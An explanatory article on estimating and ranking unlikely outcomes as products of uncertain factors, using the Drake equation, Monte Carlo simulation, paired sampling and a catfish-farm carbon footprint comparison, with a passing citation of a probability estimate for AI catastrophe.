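# Ranking Rival Outcomes with Products of Uncertain Factors, from the Drake Equation to AI Catastrophe

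## Estimating an unlikely outcome by multiplying factors

Some outcomes are so rare, or so unlike anything on record, that nobody can estimate how likely they are by counting past cases. A common alternative is to list the conditions the outcome requires, put a number on each, and multiply the numbers. Such a list is a chain, and each number in it is a factor. This method turns one unanswerable question into several smaller ones, a few of which may have good answers. But errors in the factors also multiply, so two or three poorly known factors can leave the product uncertain by a factor of millions. Such a product is nearly useless as an estimate, but it may still help rank two rival outcomes, because they often depend on some of the same factors. A factor that enters both products in the same way doesn't affect which is larger.

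### The Drake equation

The best-known chain comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI. In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake was preparing a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, on whether it made sense to listen for signals from other civilizations, and he needed an agenda. Drake and Sobel (2010), in *The Origin of the Drake Equation*, describe how he listed what one would have to know, gave each topic a symbol, and saw that the topics multiplied together gave the number N of detectable civilizations in the galaxy:

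N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

*A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters* (Glade, Ballet and Bastien, 2011) lists a full set of values as the 1961 estimates. The table shows the running product after each value.

| Factor | Meaning | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| R∗ | stars formed in the galaxy per year | 10 | 10 |
| fp | fraction of stars with planets | 0.5 | 5 |
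| ne | planets per such system that could support life | 2 | 10 |
| fl | fraction of those planets on which life arises | 1 | 10 |
| fi | fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| fc | fraction of planets with intelligence that develop detectable technology | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| L | average number of years a civilization stays detectable | 10,000 | 10 |

The first six factors give the rate at which new civilizations appear, here one every thousand years. If each lasts 10,000 years, about ten exist at any time. According to the SETI Institute's *The Drake Equation*, Drake compared this to working out how many students a university has. If 1,000 students enter each year and each stays four years, the university has about 4,000.

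A calculation that uses a single value for each factor gives a point estimate, and point estimates of N vary widely. Glade and colleagues also give a set of more recent values, which with the same L yields 700 civilizations instead of ten. Even the 1961 figures are in some doubt. Drake and Sobel recall that the first six factors multiplied to roughly 1, a thousand times the rate in the table, so N was about equal to L. *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics* (Stern and Gerya, 2024) reports that the 1961 group took both fl and fi to be 1 and let L range from 1,000 to 100 million years. The lowest values on its list multiply to 20 (the paper prints 200) and the highest to 50 million.

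Estimates vary even more across the wider literature. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) collected dozens of published point estimates of N, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, a spread of 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Sixty years of astronomy have done little to narrow the uncertainty in N. In 1961, only the rate of star formation, R∗, was based on measurements. Astronomers have since found thousands of planets around other stars, and Nadia Drake (2021) reports in *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions* that stars have at least one planet each on average. But she also quotes her father's remark that the answer would be "only as good as the thing we knew the least about". Baak and Snoek (2026) write in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* that the plausible ranges for fl, fi, fc and L can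 span tens of orders of magnitude. If fl could lie anywhere between one in a billion and one, measuring R∗ to within ten per cent still leaves N uncertain by a factor of a billion.

### Counts and single events

The Drake equation estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying a rate, a series of fractions, and a duration. The result can be any positive number. Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, points out that this product, N, is the mean number of civilizations, and that the actual number fluctuates around it as civilizations appear and die out. Under the usual assumption that civilizations arise independently, the chance that there are none at all is about e^(−N). That chance is about 1 in 22,000 for N = 10 and 37% for N = 1.

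If the expected number of civilizations, N, is 0.01, the probability of at least one is 0.00995, almost the same as N. The expected number and the probability are nearly interchangeable when N is below about 0.1.

Many questions concern an event that can happen only once, with no population of stars to multiply by. The chain then consists of conditional probabilities, each one the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened:

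P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Part of the Drake equation already has this form. Glade and colleagues observe that fl is the probability of life on a habitable planet, fi the probability of intelligence given life, and fc the probability of technology given intelligence. Their product is the probability that a habitable planet produces a technological civilization, which is 1 in 10,000 with the values in the table. The same number can be the fraction of many planets that do so or the chance that one planet does. A large enough survey would reveal the fraction, but a single event either happens or does not, and neither result is much evidence of whether the estimate was good.

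*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) treats an AI catastrophe as a single event of this kind. It assigns conditional probabilities to the premises of a many-step argument and estimates the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%.

Each factor must be estimated given the earlier ones. Suppose heavy rain has a probability of 0.1, and a river floods in one out of five heavy rains and never otherwise. The chance of heavy rain followed by a flood is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Someone who multiplies 0.1 by the overall chance of a flood, which is also 0.02, gets 0.002, which is ten times too low. The factors don't have to be independent, although Drake and Sobel call the topics in the equation "utterly independent".

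### Averages and distributions for numbers that vary widely

When estimates differ by factors of thousands, different averages give very different answers. In *Reflections on the Equation*, Drake (2013) describes asking everyone in his lecture audiences to write down a value for L. He supposes that of 100 people, 90 write 100 years, nine write 2,000 years, and one writes a billion years.

The mean answer from Drake's audience is about ten million years, but it falls to 273 years without one person's answer. The median, or middle answer, is 100 years. The geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting back, is about 154 years. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, because their base-ten logarithms are 1 and 3, which average to 2, the logarithm of 100.

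Drake concludes from the mean that L may be much larger than people imagine. But the hundred answers are opinions about one unknown average. Read that way, they amount to 99% confidence that L is 2,000 years or less, and the mean of ten million is far above almost everyone's estimate. The mean would be the correct value to put into the equation if the answers were the lifetimes of a hundred real civilizations, since the one that lasted a billion years would account for almost all the civilizations in existence at a typical moment.

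To express doubt about a factor, one can replace its single value with a distribution, which says how probable each possible value is. Two distributions suit factors that are uncertain by orders of magnitude:

- A quantity is log-uniform if its logarithm is equally likely to fall anywhere between two limits. For limits of 1 and 10,000, there is a 25% chance that the value lies between 1 and 10, and the same chance for 10 to 100, for 100 to 1,000 and for 1,000 to 10,000. The median is 100 and the mean about 1,086. An ordinary uniform distribution over the same range would put 99% of the probability above 100, which is a strong claim to make about a number one knows almost nothing about.
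- A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Take a median of 100 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The value then lies between 10 and 1,000 about 68% of the time and between 1 and 10,000 about 95% of the time, with no hard limit at either end. The mean is about 1,400, fourteen times the median.

In both cases the geometric mean equals the median.

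When the factors are distributions, their product is a distribution too. It is usually found by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this many times. A die can simulate a small case with two factors, each equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1. A roll of 1 or 2 stands for 0.01, 3 or 4 for 0.1, and 5 or 6 for 1. Rolling a 3 and then a 2 gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and rolling a 6 and then a 4 gives 0.1. After a few hundred pairs of rolls, the results settle near their true proportions, which in this case can also be worked out by hand. Of the nine equally likely combinations, one gives 0.0001, two give 0.001, three give 0.01, two give 0.1 and one gives 1. The median is 0.01. The mean is 0.137, and eight of the nine combinations fall below it. With seven factors and continuous distributions, there are too many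 combinations to list, so a computer makes the draws. Sandberg and colleagues used this method and found an empty galaxy quite likely.

Independence does matter for the mean of the product. The dice rolls are independent, so this mean is the product of the two means, 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.137. Kipping notes that this rule holds for independent quantities, but it can fail badly for others. If a single roll sets both factors, so that they are always high or low together, the only possible products are 0.0001, 0.01 and 1, and the mean rises to 0.337.

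### Doubt about the values and doubt about the chain

All of this deals with parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values of the factors. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the chain has the right factors. A Monte Carlo simulation of a given chain doesn't measure structural uncertainty, because every run multiplies the same factors.

Stern and Gerya, for example, replace fi with two new factors: the fraction of habitable planets that have both continents and oceans, and the fraction of those on which plate tectonics has operated for at least half a billion years. They estimate the first at between 0.00016 and 0.011 and the second at less than 0.17, which puts fi below about 0.002. By their account, the 1961 group set fi at 1, so the new estimate shrinks N at least five-hundredfold. It assumes that complex life needs these conditions to become intelligent, and that intelligence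 evolves on every planet that meets them. If it doesn't evolve on some of them, fi is even lower. The "Rare Earth" version of the equation, as Baak and Snoek describe it, goes further by adding five fractions that narrow habitable planets down to Earth-like ones, and it mostly predicts values of N far below 1.

Drake thought such additions were unnecessary. People often suggested a factor for bad decisions by politicians, and he answered that L already covers it, just as the seven factors cover every other proposal he had received. This is reasonable as algebra, but in practice someone who estimates fi as a single number will seldom arrive at the same product as someone who estimates its parts separately. Some omissions also can't be corrected by adding a fraction. The astronomer Jason Wright told Nadia Drake that the equation assumes civilizations stay where they arose. A civilization that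 founds a hundred others would require a multiplier greater than 1.

### Comparing two products nobody can pin down

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, reports a robust ranking from two linked versions of the Drake equation, one for biological civilizations and one for artificial ones. De Visscher concedes that comparing separate predictions from the equation looks hopeless, and a single product can be wrong by eleven orders of magnitude. The general question is whether anyone can say which of two products is larger when nobody knows either to within a factor of a thousand.

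Similarly, a traveller can compare prices without knowing the exchange rate. If a coat is marked 900 and a bag 300, the bag might cost the equivalent of two euros or two thousand. The coat costs three times as much either way, because the exchange rate multiplies both prices and cancels out of their ratio.

Two products can be ranked even when neither can be estimated well, provided the uncertainty comes from a factor they share. Suppose both include a factor s that could lie anywhere from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and the remaining factors multiply to 0.3 in the first product and 0.1 in the second. The first product then lies between 3 in ten billion and 3 in ten thousand, and the second between 1 in ten billion and 1 in ten thousand. The first is three times the second for every possible value of s, although the ranges overlap almost completely and don't show which is larger.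 If each product had its own unknown factor instead, this ranking would no longer be guaranteed.

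## Carrying the uncertainty of each factor through to the product

Factors that two chains don't share can reverse their order, and how easily this happens depends on how much uncertainty those factors add to each product. To run a Monte Carlo simulation of a single chain, one chooses a range for each factor and the shape of the distribution within it. One then draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times. From the resulting products, one can calculate the median, the mean, or the share that falls below some threshold.

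With 10,000 runs, a share near one half is accurate to about one percentage point. The mean can need far more runs, because a few enormous products may supply most of it. Separate draws also assume that knowing one factor tells you nothing about the others. (A comparison of two chains needs one exception, paired sampling, in which both use the same draw of a factor they share.)

The formula does not have to be a plain product. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) ran random draws through a ten-parameter model of how life evolves and how far its signals reach. The median probability that Earth would have received a signal by now was below 0.42, even when habitable planets were common.

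### Adding the spreads and multiplying the means

Two rules predict much of what a simulation will show. The first is that when the factors are independent, their log variances (the variances of their logarithms) add up to the log variance of the product. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The rule holds because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances.

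For a log-uniform factor that spans d orders of magnitude, the base-ten logarithm is uniform over an interval of length d. Its distance x from the middle runs from −d/2 to d/2, and the average of x² is

(1/d) × ∫ x² dx = d²/12.

The table applies this to the ranges that Sandberg and colleagues chose for every factor in the Drake equation except fl, the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises.

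| Factor | Range | Orders of magnitude (d) | Log variance (d²/12) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R∗ | 1 to 100 | 2 | 0.33 | 21.5 |
| fp | 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| ne | 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| fi | 0.001 to 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| fc | 0.01 to 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| L | 100 to 10 billion years | 8 | 5.33 | 543 million years |

The log variances add up to 6.92, so the standard deviation of the product is 2.63 orders of magnitude. The median is about 3,200, and one standard deviation either side of it runs from about 7 to 1.4 million. This is much narrower than the range found by multiplying all the lowest values and then all the highest, which runs from 0.00001 to a trillion, or 17 orders of magnitude. A product near either end of that range requires almost every factor to be extreme in the same direction.

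Because the rule squares the widths, the widest factor, L, supplies 77% of the variance although it covers only 8 of the 17 orders of magnitude. Knowing R∗ exactly would reduce the standard deviation only from 2.63 to 2.57. If factors tend to be high or low together, the sum also includes twice their covariance, and the product is more uncertain than the table suggests. Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as uncorrelated. They tested two possible links, the spread of life between planets and sterilizing gamma-ray bursts, and found only modest effects.

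The other rule, used earlier for the dice products, is that the means of independent factors multiply. If one factor X is fixed at x, the mean of the product is x times the mean of the other factor, Y. Averaging over X then gives the mean of X times the mean of Y. The means in the table multiply to about 55 million, more than 17,000 times the median. Most of this gap comes from L. One eighth of its draws exceed a billion years, and these account for 90% of its mean.

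Widening a factor's distribution while keeping its mean fixed therefore leaves the mean of the product unchanged but generally lowers the median. For a lognormal factor with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the median is one fourteenth of the mean, and for the product of two such factors it is about one two-hundredth. Widening a lognormal factor around a fixed median instead leaves the median of a product of such factors unchanged and raises the mean.

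### Nine factors and a hundred billion stars

Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented case. Nine factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a star, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely.

Someone who uses the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gets a probability of one in a billion per star and therefore expects 100 inhabited stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then e^(−100), or 3.7 × 10^−44.

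When each of the nine factors is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 instead of fixed at 0.1, the mean number of inhabited stars is still 100. But the geometric mean of each factor is 0.2/e, or about 0.074, so the geometric mean of the number of inhabited stars is only about 6. The median is slightly higher, about 9. In about a quarter of runs, the expected number of inhabited stars is below one, and an empty galaxy is quite likely. Averaged over all runs, the probability of an empty galaxy is 21.45%.

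The midpoint calculation was wrong by 42 orders of magnitude, although none of the nine factors is very uncertain. Each has a standard deviation of only 0.43 orders of magnitude, and their product has a standard deviation of 1.3. The error comes from calculating the chance of an empty galaxy at the mean number of inhabited stars, instead of averaging that chance over the distribution of possible numbers.

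Scott Alexander gives a starker example in *SSC Journal Club*, in which God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is 5 billion, but finding no aliens should not be surprising because there is a 50% chance that none exist.

### Published estimates and judged ranges

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first collected the published estimates of each factor. They picked one at random from each list, multiplied them to get N, and repeated this many times. The values of N had a mean of 53 million civilizations and a median of 100, but 30% were below 1. They took N below 1 to mean that humanity is alone in the galaxy, which here gives a probability of being alone that differs by only about 1% from the one found by averaging e^(−N). In 10% of cases N was below 10^−10, low enough for humanity to be alone in the observable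 universe.

Resampling combines one author's low value for fl with another's low value for fi, and so produces values of N lower than anyone had published. The low tail spans more than 30 orders of magnitude, while the published values of N span 11. The tail also depends on a few very low estimates. When Sandberg and colleagues varied which estimates went into the lists, the share of products below 1 ranged from 27% to 52%. The lists also record opinions, which may all be wrong in the same direction. Still, the exercise establishes that the published estimates, if taken seriously, don't justify near certainty that there are other civilizations in the galaxy.

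Their second calculation uses their own judgment of what science can support, combining the six ranges in the table with an extremely wide distribution for fl. The mean of N is 27 million, as the rule for means predicts, since fl has a mean of 0.5 and the other means multiply to 55 million. The median is 0.32. N is below 1 in 52% of runs and below 10^−10 in nearly 38%. The two calculations have means within a factor of two of each other, but their medians differ by a factor of about 300.

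### Choosing ranges and shapes

Few of the judged ranges come from measurements. Astronomical data put the rate of star formation between 2 and 16 solar masses a year, and its range of 1 to 100 is deliberately loose. The range for fc covers the estimates in the literature. The range for L stops at 10 billion years because the equation assumes a steady state, and the galaxy isn't old enough for longer lifetimes to make a difference.

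Published estimates of ne run from below 10^−12 to above 1, and much of the disagreement is about which requirements belong in ne and which in fl. Sandberg and colleagues count almost any rocky planet at a suitable distance from its star. This keeps ne between 0.1 and 1, but it moves the stricter requirements, and the doubt about them, into fl. An estimator who narrows the range for one factor by moving requirements out of it has to widen the range for the factor that receives them.

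Choosing a lognormal distribution instead of a log-uniform one affects the mean far more than the median. Suppose L had a lognormal distribution with the same median and log variance as in the table. Its mean would rise from 543 million years to 1.4 trillion, a hundred times the age of the universe, because about 4% of the draws would exceed the log-uniform distribution's upper limit of 10 billion years. But with fl set to 1, the probability that N is below 1 would fall only from about 10% to about 9%. Medians and shares of draws are therefore safer to report than means when the extremes are unknown.

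A product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution. Its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and by the central limit theorem the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, almost whatever their individual distributions. Druzdzel (1994), in *Some Properties of Joint Probability Distributions*, applied this to products of many probabilities. Claudio Maccone applied it to the Drake equation in a 2008 paper, published in a journal in 2010, that replaced each factor with a random variable. In *SETI and Darwinian Evolution Merged Mathematically*, he recalls finding single numbers "too simplistic". Forgan (2008), in *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, replaced average values with Monte Carlo runs.

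The central limit theorem is less useful when there are only a few factors and one is far more uncertain than the rest. Sandberg and colleagues found that the distribution of N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, has two humps on a log scale because the distribution of fl, the fraction of habitable planets where life arises, does too.

Fractions and probabilities can't exceed 1, but a lognormal factor with a median of 0.1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude exceeds 1 in 16% of draws. Setting those draws to exactly 1 leaves the median at 0.1. Discarding them and drawing again lowers the median by more than a third, to 0.063, and would do the same for every factor treated this way. This matters for chains made up entirely of probabilities, such as those for an AI catastrophe. A third method is to put the distribution on a quantity with no upper limit, such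 as a rate, and calculate the fraction from that, as Sandberg and colleagues do for fl.

### The dispute over the origin of life

They treat the origin of life as a random event that happens at some rate per unit of volume and time. Multiplying this rate by the volume of suitable chemistry on a planet and the time available gives r, the expected number of origins. The probability of at least one is

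fl = 1 − e^(−r),

which is close to r when r is small and close to 1 when r is large.

The time is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude and the volume by at least 20, since life may only be able to start in thin films near a source of heat. For the rate, Sandberg and colleagues use a thought experiment about proteins. A protein that had to find its folded shape by random search would need more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected those that do, but evolution could not help before life began. An unknown chemical process might have helped, though they call that speculative. They conclude that r is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude and give it a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50. They set the median at one origin per planet, which they consider high, to make their conclusion harder to reach.

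fl contributes far more uncertainty than the other factors. The log variance of r is 2,500, and that of fl is still about 850 after the cap at 1, while the other six factors have a combined log variance of 6.92. The product of those six is never less than 0.00001, so N can't fall below 10^−10 unless fl is below one in 100,000. The finding that humanity may well be alone in the observable universe therefore depends entirely on fl. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that fl can make N small by itself. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, N is below 1 in 41% of runs.

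New evidence also tends to change the estimate of the most uncertain factor the most. Taking into account that nobody has detected aliens lowers the median of fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on how strong that evidence is assumed to be. It lowers the median of L, the length of time a civilization remains detectable, by a factor of about two at most.

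Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, rebuilt the simulation and found the range for fl implausibly wide. With the published settings, only about 2% of draws give a value of fl between 1% and 99%. The rest are close to 0 or 1, so the model gives roughly even odds of life almost everywhere or life almost nowhere. Lumina tried several alternatives, including a second version of fl from the same research that gives time, volume and rate separate log-uniform ranges.

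| Treatment of fl | Mean N | Median N | N below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported by Sandberg and colleagues | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |
| Lumina's rerun | 27.8 million | 1.8 | 48% |
| Separate ranges for time, volume and rate | 8.9 million | 10^−66 | 84% |
| Fixed at 16% | 8.9 million | 500 | 17% |
| Smooth distribution with a mean of 9% | 5 million | 170 | 23% |

Lumina could not explain why its rerun gave 48% instead of 52%. The likely reason is that Lumina's formula applies the standard deviation of 50 to natural logarithms, which makes it about 22 orders of magnitude, while the paper specifies 50 orders of magnitude. Baak and Snoek also got 48% when they repeated the calculation.

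More than halving the width changes the answer little, which suggests that the main disagreement is over w, the probability that life almost never arises on a habitable planet. If life almost never arises, N is almost certainly below 1. If it almost always arises, the other factors still put N below 1 about 10% of the time. The overall probability that N is below 1 is therefore roughly w + 0.1 × (1 − w), which is 55% when w is one half and 19% when w is a tenth. The critics are right that the width of 50 is poorly supported, but the result depends far more on the even split between the two cases, which comes from placing the median at one origin per planet. The version with separate ranges puts w at 84%. Using a fixed value of 16% for fl instead would give the same mean for fl, and hence for N, but a very different median.

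Kipping and Lewis's *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) offers some support for the two peaks. They recall an old argument that an unknown compound will probably dissolve in nearly all of a row of beakers of water or nearly none, since dissolving in half would require conditions to be right at a threshold. They also show that if the ratio of the rates at which civilizations arise and die out is log-uniform, the fraction of occupied sites has a distribution that peaks near 0 and 1. But the probability in each peak depends on where the ratio's range ends, and they see no sensible lower limit. Extending the range further down enlarges the peak near 0.

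Evidence from Earth could settle the split if people agreed on how to interpret it. Life seems to have begun early in the planet's history. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculates odds of at least 13 to 1 in favour of a rapid origin on Earth-like planets, even after allowing for the possibility that intelligent observers may need an early start. If w starts at 50%, these odds reduce it to about 7%, and the probability that N is below 1 to about 16%. If w starts at 84%, they reduce it to 29%.

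Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) explain in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* why such evidence is limited. Given that life arose on Earth in time for people to notice, an early date is only a few times less likely if life arises at a tiny rate than if it arises at the most favourable one, and below a certain point, lowering the rate further makes no difference. They attribute a stronger result from 2002 largely to a prior distribution that unintentionally favoured high rates. The early date can therefore shift probability from one peak to the other, but it doesn't shorten the low tail.

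Another reply starts from the fact that life exists here. Daniel Whitmire argues in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) that we should judge this evidence as if life had not yet begun and Earth were just another lifeless planet. Starting from even odds, that puts the probability of a rapid origin above 91%. Baak and Snoek apply the same reasoning to N and rule out values so low that even one civilization in the observable universe would be very unlikely. The share of runs with N below 1 then falls from 48% to 32% for the galaxy, and the corresponding share for the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%.

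Kipping and Lewis reject this use of our existence, because observers can only find themselves where life succeeded. They add that the universe appears to be much larger than the part we can see, so life could occur somewhere even if it is too rare to expect even once in a region the size of ours. Brewer and colleagues take a middle position, in which our existence is evidence only against rates so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. On that view, Baak and Snoek's cut is too severe if the universe extends far beyond the part we can see.

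A second, independent origin of life would be much more informative. Lumina modeled the discovery of microbes on Saturn's moon Titan. It weighted each run by its value of fl, since a high fl makes the discovery more likely, and raised the range for ne to include moons. The probability that N is below 1 fell from 48.5% to 6.6%. In the version with separate ranges, it fell from 84% to the same 6.6%, because the discovery nearly eliminates the peak near 0, however large it was.

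## Comparing two products that share factors

If two outcomes both require life to arise on a planet, fl multiplies both products, so it can't affect their ranking, however uncertain it is.

### How a shared factor cancels

Let S be the product of all the factors that two chains share, and let a and b be the products of the factors that each chain has to itself. The two chains are then

A = S × a and B = S × b,

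and their log ratio is

log(A/B) = (log S + log a) − (log S + log b) = log a − log b.

S has dropped out, so A is larger than B whenever a is larger than b. This holds for any distribution of S, as long as S is positive. The distribution can be lognormal, have two humps like that of fl, or span 200 orders of magnitude.

But S cancels only if it multiplies the whole of both chains. Suppose A = S × a, but the second outcome can also come about by a route that doesn't involve S and adds 0.0001, so that B = S × b + 0.0001. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, A is larger than B when S is above 0.0005 and smaller when S is below it. A factor also doesn't cancel if it enters one chain as q and the other as 1 − q.

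Converting the products to probabilities doesn't reverse their order. If A and B are expected numbers of events, the chance of at least one event, 1 − e^(−A) or 1 − e^(−B), rises with the expected number. Capping both products at 1 also preserves the order, except that they tie if both exceed 1.

### The probability of superiority

The unshared factors are usually uncertain too, so a may exceed b in some runs of a simulation but not in others. The probability of superiority of A over B is the share of runs in which A is larger. If a and b are independent and lognormal, a short formula gives this share without simulation.

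Call the standard deviation of a factor's base-ten logarithm its spread. Let m₁ and m₂ be the logarithms of the medians of a and b, and let s₁ and s₂ be their spreads. Then log a is normal with mean m₁ and variance s₁², and log b is normal with mean m₂ and variance s₂². Their difference is also normal. Its mean is m₁ − m₂ and its variance is s₁² + s₂². (The variances add even though the logarithms subtract, because an error in either one shifts the difference.) A exceeds B when the difference is above zero, which has probability

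P(A > B) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

Φ(z) is the normal distribution function, the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The numerator is the logarithm of the ratio of the two medians. The denominator is the combined spread of the factors the chains don't share. If a is itself a product of several independent lognormal factors, s₁² is the sum of the variances of their logarithms.

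The table gives the probability of superiority for several ratios and combined spreads.

| Ratio of medians (a to b) | Combined spread 0.5 | Combined spread 1 | Combined spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| 5 | 92% | 76% | 64% |
| 10 | 98% | 84% | 69% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 98% | 84% |

A tenfold difference between medians nearly settles which product is larger when the unshared factors are known to within a factor of three or so, but it is not much better than a guess when they are uncertain by two orders of magnitude. For a 90% probability that the product with the higher median is actually larger, the base-10 logarithms of the medians must differ by 1.28 times the combined spread. If that spread is two orders of magnitude, the medians must differ by a factor of about 370.

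### Drawing the shared factor once per run

Suppose S is a rate with a spread of 2 orders of magnitude. The chains' own factors have medians of 0.1 and 0.02, each with a spread of 0.4. The ratio of the medians is 5, which has a logarithm of 0.70. The combined spread is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57. The probability of superiority is Φ(0.70/0.57) = Φ(1.24), which is 89%.

This is hard to see from the two products taken separately. Each has a spread of √(2² + 0.4²), or 2.04, so its central 95% range covers eight orders of magnitude, and the two distributions overlap by 86% on a log scale. The ratio of A to B is much less uncertain, falling between 0.6 and 43 in 90% of runs.

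A simulation reproduces the 89% only if it uses paired sampling, with one draw of S per run for both chains. If it draws S separately for each chain, the variance of S enters the denominator twice, and the result falls to Φ(0.70/√(0.32 + 8)) = Φ(0.24), or 60%. For example, in a run with a = 0.1, b = 0.02 and S = 0.00001, A is five times B. If the simulation keeps that S for the first chain but draws 0.01 for the second, B becomes 200 times A, only because the same unknown rate has two different values in one run.

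In the lognormal case, failing to pair the draws can obscure a real ranking but can't create a false one. It makes the denominator larger, which moves the probability towards 50%, but it doesn't change the sign of the numerator.

Pairing too much is the more dangerous error. An analyst can treat two unknowns as the same factor because they have the same symbol and range, when they are only similar. Suppose nine tenths of the log variance of S is common to both chains, and the remaining tenth, 0.4, is separate in each. The combined variance rises from 0.32 to 1.12, and the probability of superiority falls from 89% to 75%. When a factor is extremely uncertain, even a small unshared part of it can add more variance than all the factors that the analyst modelled as unshared.

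### Three meanings of "likelier"

"A is likelier than B" can mean that A has the larger mean, that it has the larger median, or that it is larger in most runs. With independent lognormal factors, the product with the larger median is always larger in most runs, because the formula gives more than 50% whenever m₁ is greater than m₂. The other product can still have the larger mean, because the mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times 10^(1.15s²), which grows quickly with the spread s.

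Suppose that, after any shared factors cancel, A has a median of 0.001 and a spread of 0.3, and B has a median of 0.0003 and a spread of 1. A is larger in 69% of draws, but B's mean is 0.0042, more than three times A's mean of 0.0013. The 16% of draws in which B exceeds 0.003 account for 90% of its mean. If these are probabilities, none can exceed 1, but capping B's draws at 1 lowers its mean only to 0.0040.

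Which of these matters depends on the decision. Suppose one event has a probability of exactly 1%. Another has a probability of either zero or 50%, and the chance that it is 50% is one in ten. The first event has the higher probability in 90% of runs. But someone who wins a prize if the event they name happens should name the second, because its overall probability is 0.1 × 50%, or 5%. The mean is the right probability to act on for a single event whose probability is uncertain. It is also the right basis for spending money on prevention when each event does the same harm.

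The share of runs suits claims about which quantity is larger. For example, if two people bet on which of two rates is larger, and both rates will later be measured, the size of the difference doesn't affect who wins. Medians are useful when each quantity is compared separately with a fixed limit, as when a rule applies to any process whose failure rate is more likely than not to exceed one in a thousand. They are also a fallback when the two estimates come from separate simulations, so there are no paired runs to count.

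The drawback of the mean, as with L, is that it depends on the tail of the distribution. In the lognormal example, B has the larger mean only if its spread is above 0.74. Someone who judged the spread to be 0.5 would get a mean of 0.0006 for B, less than half of A's. The medians would not change, and A would still be larger in most runs. A ranking by means is therefore of little use without a justification for the spreads.

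The median and the majority of runs can also conflict, though not for lognormal quantities. Take three dice, each with three equally likely faces:

| Die | Faces | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5 |

X beats Y in five of the nine possible pairs of rolls, even though Y has the higher median, because X's 2 and 4 each beat the 1 and its 9 beats all three faces. Y beats Z in five of nine, because its 6 beats the 3 and the 5, and its 8 beats all three faces. Z beats X in five of nine, because its 3 beats the 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat the 2 and the 4. Since X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, "larger in most runs" can't rank the three dice. Multiplying all three by a shared factor wouldn't help, since the factor cancels from every pair.

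A circular ranking cannot arise with only two chains. Three independent quantities can produce one only if at least one of the three pairwise shares is 62% or lower. Lognormal quantities never do, because their pairwise order always follows their medians.

### Shared data in life-cycle assessment

Analysts face the same problem when they compare the environmental effects of products. A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's effects from raw materials to disposal, and many of its inputs, such as electricity and transport, are uncertain and shared by the products being compared. Because the effects are added, a shared input cancels from the difference only to the extent that both products use the same amount. If one product needs three units of electricity and the other needs two, the uncertainty about one unit remains.

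Henriksson, Heijungs and colleagues (2015), in *Product Carbon Footprints and Their Uncertainties in Comparative Decision Contexts*, argue that only paired sampling is suitable for comparisons. They studied Vietnamese catfish from 36 small family farms and 36 large corporate ones. In each of 1,000 runs, they used the same draws for the supplies that both kinds of farm buy and for the warming effect of each greenhouse gas. They drew pond emissions separately for each kind of farm, since those emissions depend on how the farm operates. Both groups' footprints varied widely, but the run-by-run differences showed that fish from the small farms had the larger footprint, by a median of 824 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of fish.

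They report this difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), but that doesn't mean one product is very likely to be larger than the other. The p-value concerns whether the median difference could be zero, and running the simulation for longer can make the p-value smaller even if one product is larger in only 51% of runs.

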